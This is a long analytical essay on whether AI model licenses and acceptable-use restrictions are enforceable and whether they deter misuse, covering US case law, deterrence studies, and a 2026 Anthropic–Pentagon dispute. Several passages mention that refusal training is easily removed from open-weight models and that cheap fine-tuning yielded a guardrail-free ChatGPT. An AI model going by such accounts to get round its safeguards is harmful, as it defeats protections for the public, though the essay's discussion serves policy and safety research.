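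In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorized access to a computer. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, despite his improper reason, because he was entitled to use the database. To violate the ban, a person has to enter a part of the system that is closed to them.

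A developer who releases a model for download hands over the entire file, so no part of it is closed to the user. Some scholars have suggested that refusal training closes off part of a model, and that a user who removes the training gains unauthorized access to that part. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch. Using the model to break into a bank's computers violates the Act whether or not the model came with a license.

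The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Developers put no lock on weights they publish for anyone to download, but one could argue that the model's refusals are a lock because they keep it from reciting copyrighted text it has memorized. AI researchers and the Justice Department took this possibility seriously enough to ask the Copyright Office for an exemption to protect safety testing.

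Henderson and Lemley report that in 2024 the Office considered the exemption unnecessary, because neither bypassing a model's guardrails nor retraining it to avoid them counts as circumvention under that section. This view helps researchers, but it also suggests that developers can't use the section against people who remove safeguards for worse reasons, though a court could still disagree with the Office.

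### The case that licenses are enforceable

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues made the legal case for Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), arguing that ethical guidelines for AI depend on goodwill, whereas a license can turn the same principles into duties that a court will enforce. Several of the researchers belonged to the initiative that promotes these licenses, and one practiced at the law firm K&L Gates.

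One sample license turns a line from the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, into a promise by the user. The line opposes systems that spread lies and propaganda. The license lets the developer end the user's rights after a violation, demand the return or destruction of every copy, and publicize the violation on its website for a year. The developer could sue both for breach of contract and for infringement of its intellectual property.

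Contractor and colleagues say that a licensor must hold exclusive legal rights in the thing it licenses. Their case for infringement assumes that developers hold such rights, which Henderson and Lemley reject. The assumption is reasonable for software code, which the proposal also covers, but doubtful for model weights. Without those rights, a developer can still bring a contract claim, but only against people who agreed to the terms.

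The two papers are closer than their titles suggest on users who really did enter into an agreement. Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms might well hold up against these users, especially in places that follow the *ProCD* ruling. Narrow, specific terms with little connection to copying are the most likely to hold up. Henderson and Lemley would even welcome enforcement of some of these terms, partly because the First Amendment prevents US lawmakers from banning certain kinds of hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could prohibit.

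The wording of a restriction therefore affects how enforceable it is. A ban on generating malicious code is fairly specific, but people can dispute what counts as propaganda under the sample license's ban on "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". Henderson and Lemley expect vague terms to meet more resistance. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they discuss an older software license which said that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". They note that most users can convince themselves they aren't doing evil.

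They also acknowledged that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced" and that a volunteer developer may be unable to take on a large corporation. They suggested that developers keep a public list of violations and find lawyers willing to bring joint cases for free.

All of this is about US law. Disputes over DeepSeek's V3 license fall under Chinese law, so neither the split between US appeals courts nor the *Van Buren* ruling would decide them.

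### What developers have done

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over a responsible-use term. Developers of hosted models had suspended accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta sent copyright takedown notices after the first Llama leak but eventually gave up.

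Users have violated license restrictions despite the lack of lawsuits by developers. Stable Diffusion's license has terms that would rule out making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used the model to make them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that ran websites for making such images with altered open models. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, which binds the companies whether or not they accepted a license. Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In both situations, public officials acted under ordinary law and the developers took no part.

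Cost explains some of the developers' reluctance to sue, but Meta can afford lawyers. Henderson and Lemley put more weight on the uncertain law. They add that AI companies have another motive to stay out of court, because they train their models on data from websites whose terms often forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms would be helping those websites sue it. If it lost, anybody could use the precedent against its other terms. Meta also regularly tries to stop other companies from collecting data on Facebook and Instagram, and a defeat over Llama could weaken those cases.

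One prediction was that companies would go to court over competition long before they did over harm to the public. A dispute from late 2025 is an example of a lawsuit over use limits in which a business has money at stake, although it concerns a database and not a model. Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* reports that the legal publisher Fastcase sued Alexi, an AI company, on November 26. Fastcase said it had licensed its collection of court decisions for internal research only and that Alexi had used it to become a direct competitor. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports that Alexi denied any breach and that Fastcase ended the license before suing. Two weeks later, Alexi asked the court to restore the arrangement while the case went on.

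Fastcase had advantages that the developer of an open-weight model usually lacks. It knew its customer, had negotiated an agreement with it, and could claim to be losing business. It could also stop supplying the data, which evidently hurt the customer. A developer might know the other party and have a negotiated agreement when a large company adapts its model under a signed contract, but it has none of these advantages against the fraudster.

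Lawyers have not started telling clients to ignore license terms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the license the first legal issue for many organizations considering an open-weight model.

### What new laws could fix

Legislators could fix much of this. Congress could create a property right in weights, which would bind everyone with a copy, including people who never saw the license. It could also specify that copyright law does not displace contract terms aimed at public safety. A state legislature could not make this second change on its own, because copyright law is federal.

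Henderson and Lemley would rather lawmakers ban the harmful uses directly than create a new property right, which would also strengthen terms that stifle competition or discourage safety research. A statute does not require the user's agreement, and public officials can enforce it even if the developer has no interest in doing so.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, combines contractual and statutory duties. It requires developers of certain AI systems to put a hidden mark in the content their systems generate, and to bind licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to do so. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the underlying license is unenforceable. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since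 the duty to stop comes from the statute and doesn't depend on who owns the weights. But it is unclear whether someone with an unofficial copy counts as a licensee.

The 96 hours also start only once the developer knows about the change, and no statute can ensure that the developer finds out. Contractor and colleagues point out that an unlicensed photograph on a website is much easier to spot than unlicensed use of spelling-correction software. A language model is more like the spelling software. They suggest audits and regular reports from licensees, which could work for a corporate customer but not for someone the developer doesn't know. Three years later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) still treated the problem as unsolved.

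Lawmakers can try to make violators easier to trace, as California has with hidden marks. But the person running the model can remove the marks, and someone planning a fraud has good reason to. A download page that asks for a name may record who took a copy, but not what they did with it or who else received it.

Police sometimes identify such people through their victims, their payments or a seized computer. Even then, a use restriction adds at most a civil claim, by a company that lost nothing, to the penalties the law already imposes. That claim matters more where the conduct is legal and the user is easy to find, as with a defense contractor that accepted Meta's terms on the official download page.

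## The reply that restrictions deter some users

Defenders of use restrictions base much of this reply on the fact that many people who use AI models work for companies, which have lawyers. Contractor and colleagues point out that organizations, including those that deploy high-risk AI systems, have strict legal reviews of the software they use. A reviewer who sees that a license forbids the planned use will usually advise against it. Contractor and colleagues therefore expect companies to enforce the restrictions on themselves to avoid an expensive lawsuit.

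Klyman also expects private companies to comply with open-weight models' policies because of the legal risk, though he doubts that developers could enforce those policies in court. He adds that most users are not bad actors and may follow even an unenforced policy because they don't want the forbidden content. That is probably true, but it doesn't help defend restrictions against this argument, because these are compliant users.

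Klyman is closer to the critics on individual users. He thinks acceptable use policies may limit what corporate users do but are unlikely to fundamentally change the average person's behavior. The reply therefore applies mainly to organizations.

### How companies police themselves

Software companies' lawyers already check open-source licenses before programmers may build on someone else's code, and they prefer some licenses to others when the company plans to sell the result. Contractor and colleagues expect the same lawyers to check use restrictions, and that check doesn't require the model's developer to know the company exists.

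Developers seem to believe that lawful customers follow the terms. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024 to make partnerships with militaries easier. Deleting the ban would have been pointless if military customers were going to ignore it. However, OpenAI hosts its models, so if it had kept the ban, it would also have had to overlook those customers' requests.

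If a model's license forbids what a company plans to do, the company can drop the project or pick another model. Klyman suggests that some developers leave out restrictions because they want commercial users, whose cautious legal teams might recommend a competitor with fewer conditions. Contractor and colleagues cite research on open-source software which found that permissive licenses attract more contributors, and that people may even abandon competing projects with stricter licenses.

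Switching models is fairly easy in 2026, when several leading open-weight models come under plain Apache or MIT licenses. If a company wants to monitor its customers in a way that one developer's license forbids, and does the same monitoring with another developer's model, the restriction has added a few days of work and protected nobody. The restriction prevents harm only if the alternatives are worse or more expensive, or if the legal review leads someone to question whether the project is a good idea. That last effect may be real, but it's hard to measure.

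Self-policing can also stop useful work. Klyman notes that some developers publish research models without use restrictions because these could discourage people from attacking the models to find safety flaws. A safety test that asks a model for malicious code looks much like a forbidden use, and a cautious university lawyer would interpret the restriction the same way a cautious corporate lawyer would.

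### When a threat changes a decision

Deterrence is often described as a comparison of costs and benefits. A person refrains from a forbidden act when

$$G < pS + M$$

where *G* is the gain from the act, *p* is the chance of a sanction as the person sees it, *S* is the size of the sanction, and *M* is the moral and reputational cost, such as guilt or lost customers.

Most people considering a harmful use already face some risk under criminal or civil law. Call the chance and size of that sanction *p*₀ and *S*₀. A use restriction contributes an added sanction *S*₁, which is the penalty it threatens beyond what the law already threatens, with some chance *p*₁. It may also contribute a little extra shame or bad publicity, *m*. The restriction changes the decision only if

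$$p_0S_0 + M \le G < p_0S_0 + M + p_1S_1 + m$$

Persuadable users are those whose gain falls within this range. Compliant users, whose gain is below it, are already deterred by the law and their conscience, while committed actors, whose gain is above it, go ahead regardless. The range is only *p*₁*S*₁ + *m* wide, so a restriction that carries little threat of punishment can change the decisions only of people who were already close to undecided.

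A hypothetical company inside the range wants to sell software that helps run power grids, which is legal but which Meta's Llama policy forbids. Using Llama would earn it $200,000 more than using the next best model. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance of a dispute that would cost $10 million, mostly from withdrawing the product and losing customers. The expected loss is $500,000, which exceeds the extra earnings, so the company chooses the other model. It would do the same if the chance of a dispute were anything above 2%.

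The result depends heavily on the $10 million figure. Meta gives Llama away, so a court might award it very little. If the whole dispute cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $50,000 and the company would go ahead. The 5% probability may also be too high, since no developer was known to have sued over such a term as of 2025.

A well-informed company that cared only about expected profit might therefore ignore many restrictions. Companies probably comply more often than that, because a lawyer who approves a breach will be blamed if Meta sues but get little credit for the extra $200,000. Even a lawsuit the company wins costs money. But this caution depends on lawyers taking the threat seriously, and they have less reason to with each year that passes without a lawsuit.

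Now suppose a fraud gang expects to make $2 million from phishing emails. Its members think they have a 10% chance of going to prison and would pay $10 million to avoid it, so the expected cost is $1 million. They go ahead because the expected gain is larger and they have no moral qualms.

The license adds a civil claim by the developer to the 10% chance of prison. The developer would probably learn the gang members' names only after the police had found them, when there might be little money left to collect. If there is one chance in a thousand that the gang loses another $100,000, the expected added cost is $100. The restriction would then deter this gang only if its expected gain fell between $1,000,000 and $1,000,100.

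A merchant tempted to generate fake reviews differs from both examples. Meta is very unlikely to sue, so *p*₁*S*₁ is tiny here too. But the merchant may see fake reviews as ordinary marketing and be surprised to find them listed with fraud and defamation. That could add to the moral cost or prompt the merchant to look up consumer law. If a warning alone can have these effects, a restriction could deter some people even though nobody enforces it.

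### Warnings to computer intruders

Criminologists have tested warnings on people who were already breaking a rule or seemed about to. None of the studies below involved AI models.

The people least like the merchant were the hackers studied by Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. The researchers set up computers solely for intruders to break into. Some, chosen at random, showed a warning banner once an intruder had gained access, and the others showed no banner. They ran the experiment twice, recording 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers and then 3,768 intrusions on 502.

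The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or make repeat intrusions less frequent. Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence for cases where offenders continue but offend less or more carefully. The banner had a weaker effect on the length of repeat intrusions on computers with high bandwidth, which are more useful to attackers.

A shorter intrusion can be just as harmful, since an intruder may need only a minute to copy a file. In a later study by Maimon and others, summarized by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions.

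These intruders resemble committed actors, and most of their activity continued despite the warning. They also had more reason to hurry than a fraudster running a downloaded model on a laptop, because the owner of the computer they had broken into might be watching and could disconnect them.

### Police advertisements to buyers of cyberattacks

Customers of booter services turned out to be easier to influence. These services knock a website or home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many of the targets are people playing online games. Buying such an attack is illegal in most countries, but customers tend to believe it is more or less legal and does little harm.

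From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements to warn young people in the UK who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what followed by counting attacks with a network of decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used. They sorted the attacks by the victim's country, which they took as a rough guide to the attacker's.

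During 2017, attacks grew in both the UK and the US, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. While the advertisements ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1, which is practically flat. Attacks on the UK began growing again in August, a couple of months after the campaign ended.

This was not a randomized experiment. The advertisements ran in only one country, and something else there could have affected attacks at the same time. Just before the campaign began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over another booter service, and attacks on the UK dropped by about 20% for three weeks. The sentencing might explain the low number of attacks in January, but probably not why the trend stayed flat until the summer. Collier and colleagues believe the advertisements worked, but they are cautious about claiming a cause.

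They think the advertisements kept new customers from starting by contradicting the story that these attacks are harmless and legal. They also argue that this was not deterrence in the classical sense, in which people weigh the risk of punishment. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. The advertisements may have had no effect on existing regular customers. In the formula, the effect would be mostly on *M*.

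This supports the case for use restrictions more than the banner study does, because the merchant fits the description of a newcomer who vaguely thinks something is probably fine. But the advertisements had two advantages over a license. They came from the police and set out the criminal law, whereas a license mainly sets out what a company will allow. They also reached people as they were searching for an attack. Someone who downloads a model in March to translate menus and thinks of fake reviews in October will not see the license again unless they look for it.

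### Warnings to people seeking sexual images

Two randomized trials in Australia provide the best evidence that a warning alone can deter people. The researchers built a working bodybuilding website and promoted it to young men on social media. The site carried real advertisements alongside ones for pornography sites that did not exist. Visitors did not know they were in a study.

For the first trial, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, advertised a fake site for "barely legal" pornography, which served as a legal stand-in for images of child sexual abuse. They randomly divided the 419 people who clicked on the advertisement into five groups. One group of 100 went straight to the site's entrance page. The others first saw a full-screen warning about harm to viewers, harm to the people shown, the police's ability to trace internet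 addresses, or the possibility that the material was illegal. The researchers then counted how many people in each group tried to enter.

Of the people who saw no warning, 27% turned back, compared with 38% to 52% in the four groups that saw one. The two warnings about the law and the police worked best. Compared with people who saw no warning, the odds of turning back were about three times as high for those who read that the material might be illegal and 2.6 times as high for those who read about tracing.

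The second trial is closer to the uses that AI licenses forbid because it tested an act that affects another person. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and 528 people clicked. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site. The figure was 43% among people who read that sharing sexual images of anyone who looks under 18 is a crime, and 38% among those who also saw a short animation of a man being arrested for it.

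CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department program that reviews crime-prevention research, rates the warnings as effective based on these trials. The effects are large for a short on-screen message. They also count against the strongest form of the objection, because they show that a fair number of people who have started toward something dubious will stop when warned that it may be illegal.

The trials measured only a single click, though. The researchers knew almost nothing about the participants, and those who turned back may have found similar material elsewhere. Between 38% and 62% of the people who saw a warning tried to proceed anyway. Clicking on an advertisement out of curiosity also takes much less commitment than planning a fraud.

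### Why a license is a weaker warning

In the first Australian trial, the warnings appeared to come from the people who ran the bodybuilding site, so a private organization can evidently give a warning that people heed. The most effective messages warned about the police. A developer could do the same by stating plainly on the download page which uses are crimes. Meta's Llama policy lists many crimes, but in a legal document that most individuals probably accept without reading.

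The reader also has to believe the warning. Prichard and colleagues mention an earlier study of warnings on legal pornography. Teenagers in that study thought the message that "police may be called" was less effective than adults did, possibly because they knew more about technology and doubted the message. People who can run a language model at home are likely to know that the developer can't see them, and many would realize that a threat to trace internet addresses is false for a model running offline.

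Many downloaders never get the warning, because copies of a model circulate without their license. The others see it when they download the model, which may be months before they think of misusing it. The police advertisements and the Australian warnings, by contrast, appeared when people were about to act.

Refusal training comes closer to this. If a model is trained to refuse to write fake reviews, users who haven't altered it get a warning each time they ask for one. The merchant might then stop or reword the request. But the refusal is a technical safeguard and would work equally well under a license with no use restrictions.

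A website that hosts models could test the license itself by showing a short, plain warning to a random half of the people who click to download a model and counting how many leave. This would not measure what the others did with the model afterward, which is what matters. Until someone can observe that, the warning studies support only an educated guess that a restriction on a downloaded model probably dissuades a few people from minor misuse, and fewer than the same words would at the moment of use.

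### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Organizations that want to stay within the law are a different matter. In 2026 one of the most powerful of them, the US Department of Defense, fought hard over two use restrictions. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025.

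Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

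On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In the University of Oxford expert comment *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen calls the designation unprecedented for an American company. The designation also barred defense contractors from using Claude for their Pentagon work.

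Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views on AI, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

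The dispute is good evidence that a use restriction can matter to a lawful user, even a powerful one. If the department had thought the two clauses meant nothing, it could have left them in the contract and used Claude as it liked. Instead it demanded their removal, and when that failed, it gave up a model it was already using.

But Claude is a hosted model, which seems to explain much of the department's concern. The department feared what Anthropic might do to the model as well as what it might do in court. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorized. Attorney General Todd Blanche said, according to Fox News, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

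If the department had been running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer could not have altered that copy or switched it off. The department's lawyers might still have objected to breaking a license, and a contractor's lawyers almost certainly would have. Meta's 2024 exception gave US defense agencies and contractors permission to use Llama, which they could already download. This suggests that some lawful users want permission even when nobody can stop them, although the Chinese military researchers who built on Llama evidently did not.

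It is less clear that Anthropic's restrictions prevented anything. In its public statement on the dispute, Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. The department may not yet have wanted to use Claude for either purpose, or it may have wanted to and refrained. Afterward it turned to OpenAI, under a contract whose limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons appear to be less strict. If so, the case resembles that of the company whose lawyers recommend a different model.

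In this case the customer also punished the developer for keeping the restrictions. Supporters of the government's position think a customer in its place has to be able to do so. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other developers can now apply the deterrence formula to themselves. They may lose a contract and future government work over a clause that a large customer dislikes, and the easiest way to avoid that is to leave the clause out.

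## The reply that restrictions signal norms

Defenders of use restrictions can argue that the restrictions change what people do even if no developer ever sues anyone. A restaurant with a no-smoking sign rarely needs to call the police. Most smokers who see the sign realize that the other diners would object, and go outside. The sign also makes it easier for a diner who dislikes smoke to speak up, since pointing at a sign is less awkward than asking a stranger for a favor.

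Legal scholars call law's ability to signal norms its expressive function. Cass Sunstein wrote in the 1990s that laws can be statements of what a society values and can shift social norms even when officials seldom enforce them. Richard McAdams later described two ways this can happen. People can infer from a new rule what others approve of, and they can use the rule to predict what others will do, as drivers do with the rule about which side of the road to use.

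A license is weaker evidence than a law of what other people think. When a legislature bans something, a majority of elected representatives has voted for the ban, so people can reasonably conclude that much of the public disapproves. Meta's list of forbidden uses mainly shows what Meta wanted to rule out. A ban is better evidence of public disapproval when many developers share it. Klyman found explicit bans on harassment or abuse in 26 of 30 policies, but bans on political uses such as campaigning in only nine, and Amazon, Google and Meta were not among the nine. He warns that people who use several models may struggle to keep track of what each developer allows.

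The diner's advantage carries over to AI more easily. Suppose an online merchant asks an employee to generate fake reviews with Llama. The employee may think this is wrong but not want to lecture the boss. Pointing out that the license forbids it is easier, and that can work even if neither of them believes Meta would sue.

### Promises that a court might not enforce

Many people also keep agreements because they think they should. *Intuitive Formalism in Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2015) reviews experiments on this, including one in which participants considered whether they would cancel a car lease or an insurance policy. Some read that they were in a trial period before the contract began. Others read that the contract had begun but that they could still cancel easily and get a refund. The practical difference was negligible, yet participants were less willing to cancel when the contract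 had begun.

In another experiment, by the legal scholar Zev Eigen, participants who had seen and actively chosen a term that required a tedious task were significantly more likely to do the task than those who had no choice. In a third experiment, people imagined that they had been hurt at a health club. Those whose contract freed the club from liability were less likely to say they would seek compensation, although they didn't consider the contract any less fair than the other participants did.

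Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015), in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, found that people take informal promises seriously even when they believe that only formal ones are legally binding. But the paper also reports that people became more committed to a deal when they learned that they had legally formed a contract, even though the deal carried no formal sanctions.

This research supports the claim that a license can influence people whom no court would punish. It applies best to users who know what they have agreed to, and most people don't. Wilkinson-Ryan, a professor of law and psychology, cites an estimate that about one in a thousand online shoppers reads the standard terms. A merchant who clicks "accept" to download Llama without reading the terms doesn't know that they include a promise about fake reviews. Wilkinson-Ryan also doubts that people feel as bound to a remote, faceless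 company as they do to a local business. The experiments dealt with leases, chores and injury claims, so they offer little guidance about people planning fraud.

### What AI developers hope to signal

Contractor and colleagues describe a license as a "strong signaling mechanism" that developers can use to show they take their ethical responsibilities seriously. They also say they believe that if use restrictions become normal, people who build on AI systems will use them more responsibly, but they do not test this.

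Some of their sample clauses would be useful mainly as information. IBM had published a fact sheet on a weather model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and made very poor predictions for other places. Contractor and colleagues turned this limitation into a clause that forbids using the model to forecast the weather anywhere else. A sailor in Portugal who reads the clause has a strong reason to obey it, because the forecasts would be unreliable there. A warning in the model's documentation could serve the same purpose, though some people might take a prohibition more seriously.

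McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen licenses with use restrictions. They averaged 18 years' experience in AI, and their projects included language models, computer vision and robotics software. One spoke of a "need for people to think about how to use [models] responsibly", which is close to the expressive argument. The same developer said the team had neither the expertise nor the resources for licensing. A roboticist wanted terms against physical destruction, which other licenses lacked.

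The interviewers also asked what the developers thought their restrictions would achieve, but the paper doesn't report their answers. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that some developers choose restrictions out of sincere concern, but they provide no evidence that the restrictions influence users.

Norms among developers could matter more than norms among users, because developers decide how to train the models. Klyman notes that Meta's safety training for Llama 2 tried to reduce risks that correspond to its acceptable use policy. OpenAI removed some material that violated its policies, such as inappropriate erotic content, from GPT-4's training data. Where developers have no strong shared view that a use is unacceptable, Klyman expects them to put less effort into making their models refuse it.

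Someone who downloads a model can undo refusal training fairly easily. Knowledge that the model never acquired is probably harder to add, since the user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. A norm among developers of filtering training data could therefore hinder even a committed actor. But a restrictive license probably contributes little, because a developer worried about weapons can filter the data and still publish the model under the MIT license, which doesn't restrict use.

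### How a norm might reach a committed actor

A norm against fraud won't make a fraudster honest, but the fraudster may need help from people who follow it. A programmer might have to adapt the model, or a cloud company might have to supply the computers. Even if the fraudster has never read the license, the restriction hinders the fraud if either of them refuses to help because of it.

This works only if four things happen: the fraudster needs a helper, the helper finds out what the model is for, the helper refuses because of the license but would otherwise have helped, and the fraudster fails to find a replacement. If the chances of these were one in two, one in two, one in ten and one in five, each given that the earlier ones had happened, the restriction would stop one fraudster in 200.

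These numbers are invented, but even one in ten seems too high for the third. Fraud is already a crime, so a programmer who would knowingly assist with it is unlikely to refuse because a license forbids it. A biologist willing to help with mass murder seems even less likely to be deterred by an acceptable use policy.

The license is more likely to make a difference where the planned use is legal but divisive, such as military work. In the best-documented case, however, researchers at three Chinese institutions built ChatBIT on Llama despite Meta's ban on military use, and any refusals to help evidently didn't stop them. Still, colleagues at a Chinese military academy would hardly treat an American company's disapproval as a norm of their own profession, though engineers in California might.

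The nearest thing to evidence for this reply is a news report, cited by Henderson and Lemley, that a prominent researcher quit Google because the company had trained a model on text generated by GPT-4. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Google denied the training, and the researcher rejoined the company soon afterward. The restriction also protected OpenAI's business, not public safety. But if the report is right, the researcher quit at least partly over a use restriction.

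Many others ignored the same restriction. Henderson and Lemley describe many datasets and models based on the output of OpenAI's models, including one openly called GPT4All. Their makers were mostly researchers and developers, the people one would expect to care most about the field's norms.

Committed actors may also now need fewer helpers. The hacker discussed in the Lawfare commentary gave AI models vague instructions and left much of the technical work to them. A human assistant might have asked what the work was for and quit, whereas an open-weight model with its refusal training removed will generally comply.

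### Signals that cost nothing

People learn most from signals that are expensive to fake. A long warranty on a toaster is reassuring because a company that makes bad toasters would lose money on it. A ban on using an AI model for fraud costs a careless developer no more than a careful one, so customers can't use it to tell the two apart.

Klyman suggests that some companies may publish acceptable use policies as public relations, since a policy costs them nothing if they don't invest in enforcing it. He also gives low cost as one explanation for why open-weight developers listed more forbidden uses than closed ones, but that difference could easily be chance. The averages differed by 4.5 uses, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely the developers in a group differ, was 13.5 for the open group and 15.1 for the closed group. The samples were also small, with 12 developers in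 one group and 18 in the other.

Developers' actions when a restriction becomes expensive are more revealing. Meta exempted US agencies and contractors from its military ban within days of the Reuters report on ChatBIT. OpenAI reportedly dropped its ban on military uses to make partnerships easier. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so people have good reason to believe it was serious about those limits.

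Developers can also undermine their own signals by how they train their models. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice even though the developers' terms ruled out such uses. A user who asks about a rash and gets a confident answer will reasonably conclude that the developer does not object to medical questions.

A restriction can influence users even if it takes little money or effort to adopt. The restaurant's sign costs a few dollars, and it works because smokers care what the other diners think, whether or not the owner is sincere. How easy restrictions are to adopt is a bigger problem for the claim that a license shows a developer to be responsible. Critics already accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means putting on a show of ethics without changing what they do, and Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that unenforced licenses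 could make this worse.

### Safety research and the proposal for a safe harbor

Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictions may discourage honest research without impeding malicious users. Their example is Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, which bans circumventing or removing safety measures. The Llama 4 policy has the same ban. A researcher who wants to know how easily a criminal could remove the model's refusal training has to try it, which breaks the policy, while a criminal would do it despite the policy.

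Developers of hosted models can also close a researcher's account. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with acceptable use policies, which found that none of them fully exempted researchers. Some terms were intimidating in themselves. Midjourney, an image-generation company, warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were investigating at the time whether AI models could reproduce copyrighted material, and Midjourney removed the line after they raised concerns.

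It is hard to say how much research has been lost, because studies that researchers decide not to start leave no record. Some researchers clearly continue, including Henderson, who has co-written several studies of how to remove safeguards. In one, spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's customization service produced a version of ChatGPT without guardrails. A graduate student with no law professor to consult may be more cautious.

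If the terms deter researchers, people are following rules that no developer has enforced in court, much as the expressive argument predicts. But a restriction that deters safety researchers and not fraudsters makes it harder for defenders to find the model's weaknesses.

The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a promise that a developer will not suspend or sue people who test its models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. For a downloaded model, the developer could add an exception to the license. It would give up very little, because a fraudster posing as a researcher would only gain permission for what they were going to do anyway. The developer could also limit the exception to testing, so that it does not cover publishing a version of the model without safeguards.

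As of 2025, supporters had made limited progress. The US Copyright Office took the view that bypassing guardrails doesn't count as breaking a digital lock. This eases one legal worry, but researchers can still face claims for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley reported that the Llama 3.2 clause still came with no safe harbor for good-faith research.

### Whether restrictions create false security

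Henderson and Lemley also worry that people will rely on restrictions that don't work. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on the risks of open-weight models, including whether they could make AI systems less fair in areas such as health care and housing. Meta responded by citing its guides for responsible use and the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. In its report, the agency then raised the possibility of a government body reviewing and approving model licenses before developers release the weights.

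According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation prefers highly open models whose licenses do not allow unethical use. This is some evidence that governments notice the norms that license restrictions signal.

A lawmaker who thinks a license prevents misuse may see less need for a law, but it's difficult to show that this has happened. California's legislature relied on license terms in its AI Transparency Act, but it also placed duties directly on developers. It may have been unwilling to pass anything stronger. The risk of false security is probably greatest for catastrophic misuse, where a policy's ban on biological weapons looks impressive but has the least influence on the people it targets.

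### What researchers have measured

The most recent large study of these licenses comes from some of their leading supporters. For *New Tools are Needed*, McDuff, Contractor, Klyman and Tim Korjakow built a website that generates customized licenses. Each license contained ten mandatory restrictions, and users could add up to 15 more. People created 308 licenses in the 14 months to May 2025, excluding obvious tests. About half of users customized the restrictions.

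Restrictions on activities that risk death or bodily harm were among those users chose least often. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine how a text generator could lead to such harm. If so, the choices reflect which harms people can easily imagine, and a norm based on them would be weakest for the most serious harms.

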